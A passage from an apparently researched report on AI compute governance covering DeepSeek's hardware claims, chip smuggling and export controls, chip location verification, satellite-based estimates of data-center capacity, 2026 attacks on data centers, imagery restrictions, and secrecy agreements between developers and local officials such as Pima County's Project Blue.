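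DeepSeek did little to discourage the confusion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) contrasted the company's "just 2,048" H800s with rivals' clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. This compared the chips used in one DeepSeek run with the largest clusters its rivals had built.

### A $589 billion misreading

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to that point. DeepSeek had published its V3 figures, including the $5.6 million, a month earlier. But many people first came across that number after DeepSeek released R1 on January 20 and its app climbed to the top of Apple's download chart. They compared it with the billions that American labs were spending each year.

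That comparison set the cost of one final training run against whole companies' budgets. A fairer one would have used a single American run priced the same way, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which cost about $62 million at $2 per GPU-hour, close to GPT-4's reported cost. By that measure DeepSeek's saving was still large, but roughly elevenfold rather than a thousandfold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month that V3 was much cheaper than American models of similar quality, but by far less than people were suggesting. His company competes with DeepSeek and favors export controls, but the cost comparison supports his claim.

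The misreading probably didn't cause the whole loss. An investor who understood the figure could still have worried that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Instead, labs used better methods to train more ambitious models, and their spending on compute kept growing. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day, and by October 2025 the company was worth $5 trillion.

DeepSeek's figure was accurate and the warning appeared right next to it, so more careful wording would have helped only a little. A rough figure for DeepSeek's total compute would have helped much more, but DeepSeek had reason to withhold it.

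### Who gains from a high or low count

A Chinese lab that admits to having restricted chips risks prosecution for its suppliers and American sanctions for itself. Reporting fewer chips also makes its engineers look better. But a lab that wants the controls lifted has reason to stress how much they hurt. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been an obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

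American labs would benefit if DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 H100s, because its success would then be less of a threat to their methods and valuations and a better argument for stricter controls. Officials who want tougher enforcement also benefit from evidence of smuggling. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls, but published no evidence. Nvidia, which wants to keep selling in China, replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

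Chinese companies may also overstate how much they rely on domestic chips, because Beijing wants to reduce China's dependence on American chips. A company can truthfully describe training one model on Huawei chips without mentioning that it trains another on Nvidia's.

### Traces in the weights

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue, provided the first detailed public evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. It uses only the model weights that the Chinese labs publish.

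Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers that it calculates from a starting number, the seed. These numbers also depend on how many processor cores the chip has. The B200 has 148 and the GB200 has 152, while Hopper chips such as the H800 have a different number from either. Training adjusts the random-looking numbers but doesn't erase every trace of the originals. DePue recovered those traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced them.

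A search that large will turn up some matches by luck. DePue calculated that the best lucky match should reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation. The best matches for six recent Chinese models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

V3 matched Hopper, as DeepSeek had reported. Both versions of DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell. Newer models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group also matched Blackwell, but the latest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent still matched Hopper. DePue estimated that the larger version of V4 needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000 chips.

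This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, as US officials had alleged without publishing technical proof. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on them, since a lab could create the starting numbers on one machine and train on another. It doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. DeepSeek might have rented them abroad, as ByteDance apparently does in Malaysia. The method also can't test the 2025 allegation that DeepSeek had H100s, because all the Hopper chips (H800s, H100s and H200s) produce the same trace.

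The method may not work for long. Now that DePue has published it, a lab can generate its starting numbers on an ordinary processor and leave no sign of which AI chip it used.

### Evidence of smuggling

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Nvidia says it never knowingly sold advanced chips to a company that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

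Huang's statement matters because Nvidia had an interest in denying the problem, but court cases give a better idea of how smuggling works. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used the same route, moving chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars with shell companies and false paperwork. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) uses Chinese purchasing records to identify buyers that the United States had specifically barred.

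Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The low end is fewer than the number of H100s and H800s that SemiAnalysis thinks DeepSeek alone had. The high end would be many times DeepSeek's stock, and enough to change any judgment about whether the export controls work.

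Some chips may also have reached Chinese companies without smuggling. Stanciuc (2026) reported in June that officials feared the rules had let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad (*Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). Before the government issued new guidance to close the gap, a company could have truthfully disclosed such a purchase, and an export officer might have had no grounds to object.

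### Licenses, reports and the diffusion rule

BIS can attach conditions to a license, such as forbidding the buyer to move or resell the chips without permission. In September 2024 it offered to let approved foreign data-center operators receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. To be approved, an operator had to tell BIS about its customers and security and agree to inspections and regular reports. Earlier that year BIS proposed the rule on foreign cloud customers that Biden's executive order required, but it hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office.

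The most ambitious scheme was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS issued in January 2025, a week before the change of government. It placed no cap on the United States and 18 close allies, and kept the existing bars on China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries were each capped at 790 million units of "total processing performance" through 2027. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 counts as 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units, so the cap was about 50,000 H100s. Orders below about 1,700 H100s didn't count toward it.

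Large operators could have avoided the national caps by accepting security rules and reporting duties. An American cloud company with the broadest approval could have put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one capped country. BIS would have needed to know the company's worldwide total to enforce that limit, so the diffusion rule would have collected more information about where compute was located than Biden's reporting rule for large training runs. It would also have put the locations of most of the world's large AI clusters in one agency's files.

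The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with countries it relegated to second-class status. The last complaint was fair, since the caps covered friendly countries such as Switzerland and Poland. But the administration could have dropped the caps and kept the reports. Instead, it warned exporters about signs of diversion and left much of the checking to them. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that American officials had found gaps in Nvidia's own checks.

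### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification would have the chip itself provide some of the evidence. In the version that relies on timing, each chip holds a secret digital key that its owner can't read. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

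greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore checks a chip in a data center across the strait in Malaysia and gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300,000 km per second × 0.003 seconds ÷ 2 = 450 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. In practice it would take about 20, because light travels a third slower in optical fiber.

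A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a location check but can't speed it up. A relay in Malaysia that passes messages to a chip in China only adds to the delay. To fake the location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and install it in a device near the server, which is difficult if Nvidia has protected the key well. False alarms would be the more common problem, since a congested network can make a chip that hasn't been smuggled look too far away. A slow reply should lead to another test or an inspection rather than an accusation.

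The server needs to report only that a chip is outside China, not its exact address or what it is computing, so the test can't detect a Chinese lab that uses the chip over the internet from Beijing.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed mandatory tracking in March 2026, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less worried in private. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill that would require tracking, said Nvidia staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is not a neutral source, and he acknowledged that Nvidia put nothing in writing. His account became more believable on November 30, when Nvidia said it would require customers outside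 the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. Nvidia had introduced the software a year earlier for customers to monitor their own chips.

China has a different objection. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether H20s contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders track them or shut them down. Nvidia denied it. A location check doesn't require an off switch, but a foreign customer can't easily confirm that a chip's software does only what the maker describes. Buyers outside China have the same problem, and the worry could push some of them toward Chinese chips. Nvidia could reduce the worry by letting independent experts inspect the code that answers the server.

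### The Chip Security Act

The bill Foster co-sponsored, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025 and doesn't require timing signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee approved in March 2026, which lets the Commerce Department choose from several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America also lists company attestations, which would again leave the government relying on the owner's word.

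Rehman rightly points out that audits on predictable dates give smugglers time to prepare. In a March 2026 case, prosecutors alleged that people diverting servers to China had set up dummy machines to fool inspectors. Surprise visits would make that harder, especially if combined with timing checks, because a dummy machine can't sign a reply.

The committee's version is also slow. It would give Commerce a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law this month, basic tracking might not start until December 2027, and better tracking until late 2030. Companies would also have to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when someone has tampered with it.

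As of early December 2026, the act was not yet law. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. One of those other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, which location checks can't detect. Lawmakers hadn't yet released the final text, so the deadlines and the choice of methods could still change.

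The committee's version would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and end user of every advanced chip exported, but wouldn't require it to. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. The record would be the most useful tool for enforcement, since officials could compare it with what inspectors find. It would also be valuable to a thief, though BIS could limit the damage by recording only the country and owner for most chips.

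## Estimating data centers from satellite images

Nobody can hide a building that holds a hundred thousand H100s, though a smuggler can move eight of them on a pallet. The biggest AI data centers draw as much power as a mid-sized city and need rows of large fans outside to keep the chips from overheating. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate how much compute such sites hold. It doesn't need the owners' cooperation, so a company that doesn't disclose a site's size may not keep it secret for long. A public map of AI data centers could also help attackers choose targets, and Iran and Ukraine both attacked data centers in 2026.

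### From fans to chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers usually start looking for a site in news stories, company announcements, social media and other databases, which often give only a city or county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They identified the buildings on it as Amazon's because they resembled the company's buildings in Indiana. While searching for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

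Warehouses and factories can look like data centers from above, so the researchers check for equipment that a warehouse wouldn't need. Cooling units, on the roof or around the building, appear as rectangles with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a neat row along a wall. Nearly every data center also has a substation, where power arrives from the grid. In the United States the substation looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables, but in China it is often indoors.

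Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 can show when a company cleared the land and put on the roof, but each pixel covers about ten meters, which is too large to show a cooling fan. To count fans, Epoch AI buys images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. It sometimes also uses video and heat images from drones to tell whether a site is running.

Permits contain much of the information missing from the images. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and power of its generators. Some applications also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. The total backup capacity often matches the site's full power needs, but it is becoming a less reliable guide at the largest AI sites, many of which install much less backup than that.

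Cooling is the most useful thing to measure, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. A site can't run more computers than it can cool. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans. Two formulas then turn a count of cooling units into a number of chips:

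IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × allowance for other IT equipment)

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. The allowance in the second formula covers processors, memory and networking, which together can add about three quarters to the electricity the AI chips use. Epoch AI rarely knows which chips are inside a building, so it usually assumes that a company fills a new building with the kinds of chips the company was acquiring about three months earlier. Epoch AI then converts those chips to H100-equivalents.

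Epoch AI has learned the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly exact. Where it had another reference figure, such as a known number of chips, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. These results slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted its model to fit the reference data. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

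Misidentifying equipment can cause large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which cool by evaporating water. Their resulting estimate of 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. Such mistakes are easier to catch with several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

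### Google's Omaha site

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good example because a permit provides a check on the images. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, and by the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

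144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Yet *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's database entry for the site, gives each building only 79 megawatts of IT power. Dividing 210.5 megawatts by an ordinary overhead of 1.1 or 1.2 would give 175 to 190 megawatts, so Epoch AI must have used a much larger allowance or some other evidence. A larger allowance is plausible, since operators often install spare towers, and Epoch AI warns that a tower's real capacity can be half or double the prediction depending on how the operator runs it. But the permit confirms only the cooling capacity, and someone with only the image could easily have credited the building with twice as much computing equipment.

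The entry also shows how much depends on the choice of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site has three working buildings and expects two more.

| Building | Operating from | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
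| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,100 |

Together, the working buildings have 237 megawatts and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. Applying the factor of 1.4 to the power gives a range of 169 to 332 megawatts. The compute is even less certain, because Building 3 is estimated to have over twice the compute of Building 2 on the same power, and the difference comes entirely from the assumption that Google installed newer chips there. If Building 3 has the same mix of chips as Building 2, the site's total is about 136,000 H100-equivalents.

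Epoch AI also has to estimate when a building starts operating. It counted Building 1 as operating because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five. For Building 3, it saw little work left to do in mid-May 2026 and guessed that operations would start at the end of June. Its longer-term forecasts are much weaker, because about 78% of the compute it projects for Omaha in 2028 would be in Buildings 4 and 5, and the land for both was still empty in May.

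### How much of the world's compute the database covers

When the database launched, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their total at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. By late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 sites totaling 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. On December 3, it estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Anyone can download the data and republish it with credit, according to the database's documentation, Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025).

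The largest site by power is Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic and has 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power (946 megawatts) but more compute, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. New Carlisle had about 470,000 at the end of 2025, so an estimate of Anthropic's total compute from then is now well out of date.

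Epoch AI's launch forecasts are old enough to compare with its later estimates. It expected Amazon's Indiana site, Colossus 2 and Abilene to pass one gigawatt of total power (including cooling) by July 2026, and the November figures suggest that all three have. It expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about a quarter more than its estimate in late November. It also expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to pass one gigawatt in May, but Prometheus isn't among the five largest sites, the smallest of which has 473 megawatts of IT power. Unless Epoch AI now counts Prometheus's several locations separately, that forecast was far too high. Because the forecasts and the later figures are both Epoch AI's own estimates, comparing them tests its forecasts of construction but not its way of measuring compute.

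The missing half of the world's compute probably includes many sites below 100 megawatts, which attract less news coverage. Outside the United States, permits are often unavailable online. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to assess from images because they have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI thinks this design will become less practical as chips get hotter.

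The method also works in countries where companies disclose little. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied it to a campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest by AI compute. They estimated that the campus had up to 286 megawatts of IT power for AI, about 30% as much as Colossus 2, but only about 7% as much compute, because Huawei's chips do much less computation per watt.

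### What images add to permits and press releases

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long tracked nuclear weapons, tested how much satellite images add to other public evidence. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two data centers with what their owners had announced or obtained permission to build.

The first was a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024, that construction had begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site, so the announcement was accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked unfinished in August. Khazna might have meant something narrower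 by "steel structures", but the schedule also slipped. In 2024 it promised the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, while the April release gave December 2026 for the first phase.

Images were therefore most useful for checking progress over time. FAS found them much less useful for monitoring a finished site, where little changes except the cars in the parking lot, or for finding a data center that nobody had reported. That fits with Epoch AI's practice of starting from news and documents. FAS acknowledges an earlier warning from researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or how much power they use, but responds that images can still verify construction and support rough estimates of capacity. For the second site, xAI's original Colossus in Memphis, calculations from the cooling equipment gave a range of about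 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300.

The Memphis site is also the best example of images helping residents. xAI had installed gas turbines to power the data center, and according to FAS, its permits allowed 15. In the spring of 2025, aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

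Ordinary photographs were enough here because a permit that limits the number of turbines can be checked by counting them. Photographs can't show how many turbines were running, which matters more for air pollution, but heat images might. FAS suggests testing heat images on data centers, now that a satellite launched in March 2026 can take them with 3.5-meter pixels. The photographs gave residents evidence that xAI had not volunteered, and rivals learned little from them because xAI had already advertised the size of its cluster.

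### What no image can show

A lab's rivals and regulators mostly want to know what happens inside its data centers, which satellite images don't show. Epoch AI lists the Omaha site's user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Google owns the chips, but the buildings look the same whether they serve DeepMind, Google's other products or its cloud customers. For the same reason, Epoch's database is of limited use to export-control officials, who need to know who is renting the chips.

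The size of a training run is harder to estimate, since even a lab's total compute gives only a loose upper limit. If every chip at Omaha worked on one run for 90 days at 40% utilization, the run would total about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. But Google could also spread one run over several sites or train nothing at Omaha.

Satellite images can reveal some facts about a data center's interior during construction, before the roof hides it. FAS notes that images of a half-built hall can show its foundations, which indicate how many rows of equipment will fit.

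### Attacks on data centers in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and damaged a third in Bahrain. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the strikes disrupted banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf for more than 24 hours.

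The damage lasted much longer than the outage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the fire-suppression systems caused water damage on top of the structural damage. In September, AWS concluded that it couldn't restore data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had recovered from copies stored elsewhere.

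Those were general cloud facilities, but Iran has also threatened a site built for AI, OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. On April 3, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a general in Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, released a video that opened with a blurred satellite view of the desert and then switched to sharp night footage of the campus, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google" (The Next Web, 2026). Zolfaghari said Iran would strike if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. In October, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council threatened to attack data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables if the war escalated again, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026).

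In the same month, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The Council on Foreign Relations says the Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100s that Russia can't easily replace. So AI facilities outside the Gulf are at risk too.

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the United Arab Emirates was revising its plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in response to the threat (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan as a network of smaller, hardened sites in place of one ten-square-mile campus. This would make each site less valuable to an attacker, whether or not the attacker knew where it was.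 It would also make the country's compute harder for outsiders to count, since Epoch AI and FAS both have the most trouble with small sites.

### Limits on imagery

Satellite companies tried to reduce the risk by restricting their images. Early in the war, the American company Planet Labs delayed new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the delay didn't cover Iran, so the purpose was to protect people and bases in the Gulf. On March 10, Planet extended the delay to two weeks (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). Vantor, the other big American provider, was also delaying or blocking images.

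A Planet spokesperson told reporters that the company itself decided on the March delay after consulting experts inside and outside government (The Spokesman-Review, *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*). But in April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold images of the region indefinitely, according to The Jerusalem Post. Planet applied the request to images going back to March 9. The request was voluntary, but the government is these companies' largest customer.

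Planet began restoring access in July, and by October the restricted zones had shrunk considerably, according to the image reseller Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*. At their widest, they had included some places in Europe and North America. Epoch AI depends on commercial images, and has used ones from Vantor, Airbus and resellers including Apollo Mapping. Someone repeating the Ajman study in May 2026 could have followed the construction with Sentinel-2, but would have struggled to buy an image sharp enough to count the fans.

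The restrictions probably kept little from Iran. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarizes an opinion article by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. It cites Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, who said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported that Russian imagery also helped Iran.

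Journalists lost more, because commercial images had helped them show early in the war that damage to American bases was worse than the Trump administration had acknowledged. After the April request, the *Washington Post* had to work from 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media. Kelevitch (2026) explains in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the newspaper checked 109 of them against free Sentinel-2 images and documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. If free images with ten-meter pixels can confirm damage at a base, they can also show where a data center is, since a single hall may be hundreds of meters long.

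### What a published map gives an attacker

Epoch AI's database probably played no part in the March attack. The database had launched four months earlier with only American sites, and it mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 or weren't built for AI. Iran could have found Amazon's sites without it, and Stargate's owners had publicly announced their campus. Zolfaghari's video mocked Google for blurring an area that everyone already knew about.

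Anyone who objects on security grounds to publishing where data centers are has to say which facts about their location should stay secret, because some are much more useful to an attacker than others.

| Fact | Where an outsider can find it now | What a published version adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | News, company announcements, free images | Almost nothing |
| Size | Estimates from images and permits | A ranking of targets by value |
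| Outdoor equipment | Commercial images, permits, some utilities | Less work to identify each item |
| Equipment the site can't run without, and spares | Mostly inside the company | A way to do lasting damage with little effort |
| Indoor layout, and which customers are in which hall | Mostly inside the company | A choice of whom to harm |
| Guards, cameras and air defenses | Partly visible from outside | Help in getting past them |

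An attacker with its own satellites and drones would gain most from Epoch AI's ranking of sites by computing power. Iran could find a gigawatt campus without it, but a consistent list of H100-equivalents could help it choose between several. The gain still looks small, because companies boast about their largest sites and Iran seems to choose targets partly for their fame. It threatened Stargate, a site still under construction, because destroying OpenAI's flagship would embarrass the United States.

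A small group of saboteurs couldn't hit a building with a drone from hundreds of miles away, and might not have anyone who could read a satellite image. Epoch AI publishes annotated images that outline the cooling units, generators and substations at some sites, which would save the group some work. But Memphis's utility had already published a marked-up aerial view of the Colossus substations in July 2024, more than a year before Epoch's database launched. Air-quality permits that list backup generators are also public, so an attacker could work out how much of a site would keep running without the grid.

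If Epoch AI removed the outlines from its images but kept the totals, forecasters would lose almost nothing. Residents would lose more, because people in Memphis needed to count individual turbines rather than know the site's H100-equivalents. The details that would help a saboteur most, such as which transformers have no spare or how the guards work, aren't in the database and wouldn't help forecasters or residents. An owner can keep those details secret without hiding the building.

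Delaying images is a sensible way to protect troops, aircraft and ships because they move, but an attacker can find a data center about as easily in an image from last year as in one from this morning. Epoch AI updated its Omaha entry in September 2026, and the entry relies on an image from May. Fresh images matter more right after an attack, when the attacker can use them to check whether it hit the power supply and decide whether to strike again. It is therefore reasonable for imagery companies to briefly delay pictures of a damaged site. Blocking a whole region indefinitely, as happened in April, goes much further than protecting data centers requires.

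## Data-center secrecy and the people who live nearby

People who live near a proposed data center need information about it before local officials sell the land, rezone it or promise it water. At that stage, the developer has often asked those officials to keep quiet. Satellite images can't show a data center before it is built, and permits often come late in the process.

Residents mostly need to know four things about a data center: which company will run it, its peak power (the most electricity it will draw at any one time), how much water it will use, and what generators or gas turbines it will have on site. Knowing the company lets them look up how it has behaved elsewhere. Peak power determines how much the local utility must build, and other customers may end up helping to pay for it. Some cooling systems evaporate large amounts of water, and on-site generators and turbines, like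 xAI's in Memphis, pollute the air nearby. Grid operators and energy officials need the power and generation figures too, but for every site in a region. None of these people needs to know how many chips a site holds or what they compute.

### How the agreements work

Data-center developers commonly ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep certain information secret, before describing their plans. AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development* reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had an NDA. Wisconsin Watch found NDAs in four of Wisconsin's seven major pending projects, including a Meta data center that officials in the small city of Beaver Dam kept hidden for more than a year. Louisiana officials sometimes deal with both the state's NDAs and the company's.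 According to The Lens' *‘A muzzle on elected officials’* (2026), Meta made everyone in the negotiations for its Hyperion site sign the company's own NDA.

The NDAs that data-center developers ask officials to sign are often vague. *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* (Huangpu, 2026) describes at least eight NDAs that Pennsylvania officials signed, most of which didn't specify what counted as confidential. Amazon's agreement with a state cabinet secretary covered anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential". An official who misjudges what is confidential could face a lawsuit from the company for disclosing information, or break open-records law by withholding it. Minnesota Reformer's *Bipartisan bill banning local officials from signing NDAs moving through Legislature* reports that some agreements in Minnesota covered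 a site's owner, its expected water and power use, and even the existence of the agreement.

### Project Blue

In 2023 Pima County, which includes the city of Tucson, Arizona, agreed to hide the role of Amazon's cloud business in a proposed data center code-named Project Blue. The secrecy was to last five years or until the project was finished, whichever came first. Arizona Luminaria (2025), a local news site that obtained the agreement, reported that the county also promised not to tell its own staff who the user was unless the law required it. If anyone requested the information under open-records law, the county would give the company ten days' notice so the company could ask a court to block the release.

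The county's procurement director signed the NDA under authority the elected supervisors had delegated, and a city official signed one for Tucson. Supervisor Matt Heinz told Arizona Luminaria that he was bound by an NDA he hadn't known existed. Tucson's mayor, Regina Romero, met the project's leaders in 2023 but said she didn't know the project was a data center.

In June 2025 the supervisors voted 3–2 to sell county land to the developer, Beale Infrastructure. Amazon's name became public a month later, when the county administrator answered a records request with a memo that included it, possibly breaching the NDA. Amazon said it had no commitment to the project. Tucson then published an information page to fill what City of Tucson's *Project Blue* called a "communication void" left by the NDA.

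Beale wanted Tucson to annex the site so that it could use city water for cooling. After fierce opposition, the city council unanimously refused in August. Beale kept the site under county control and switched to air cooling, which needs much less water. Amazon then withdrew because its operations weren't compatible with air cooling, three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star, and Beale began negotiating with Meta.

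The NDA kept Amazon's name secret for about two years, but the project still lost its water supply and its intended customer. An open process might have ended the same way, because many residents objected mainly to using so much water and power in a desert during a long drought. But officials would have heard those objections before the land vote, and Beale could have settled on a cooling system before looking for a customer.

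In September 2025 the supervisors voted 4–1 to require public disclosure of a project's details at least 90 days before any county vote on it. They also limited new NDAs to 180 days, with possible extensions, Arizona Luminaria reported. Steve Christy, who cast the only no vote, said the rules risked signaling that the county wasn't "open for business".

The disclosure rule has a gap because a developer can change its customer after the last vote. When Heinz confirmed Amazon's departure in KGUN 9's *Amazon Web Services no longer attached to Project Blue*, he said he didn't know who the new operator might be and that this wasn't really the county's role. Opponents urged the county to refuse to close the sale, though one acknowledged that Beale would probably sue (Axios, *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*, 2025). Site work had begun by April 2026 (Schutte,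 *Site Work Begins at Project Blue Data Center Near Houghton and I-10*, 2026), and the project now aims to finish in 2028 (Kunichoff, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, 2026).

### The industry's reasons

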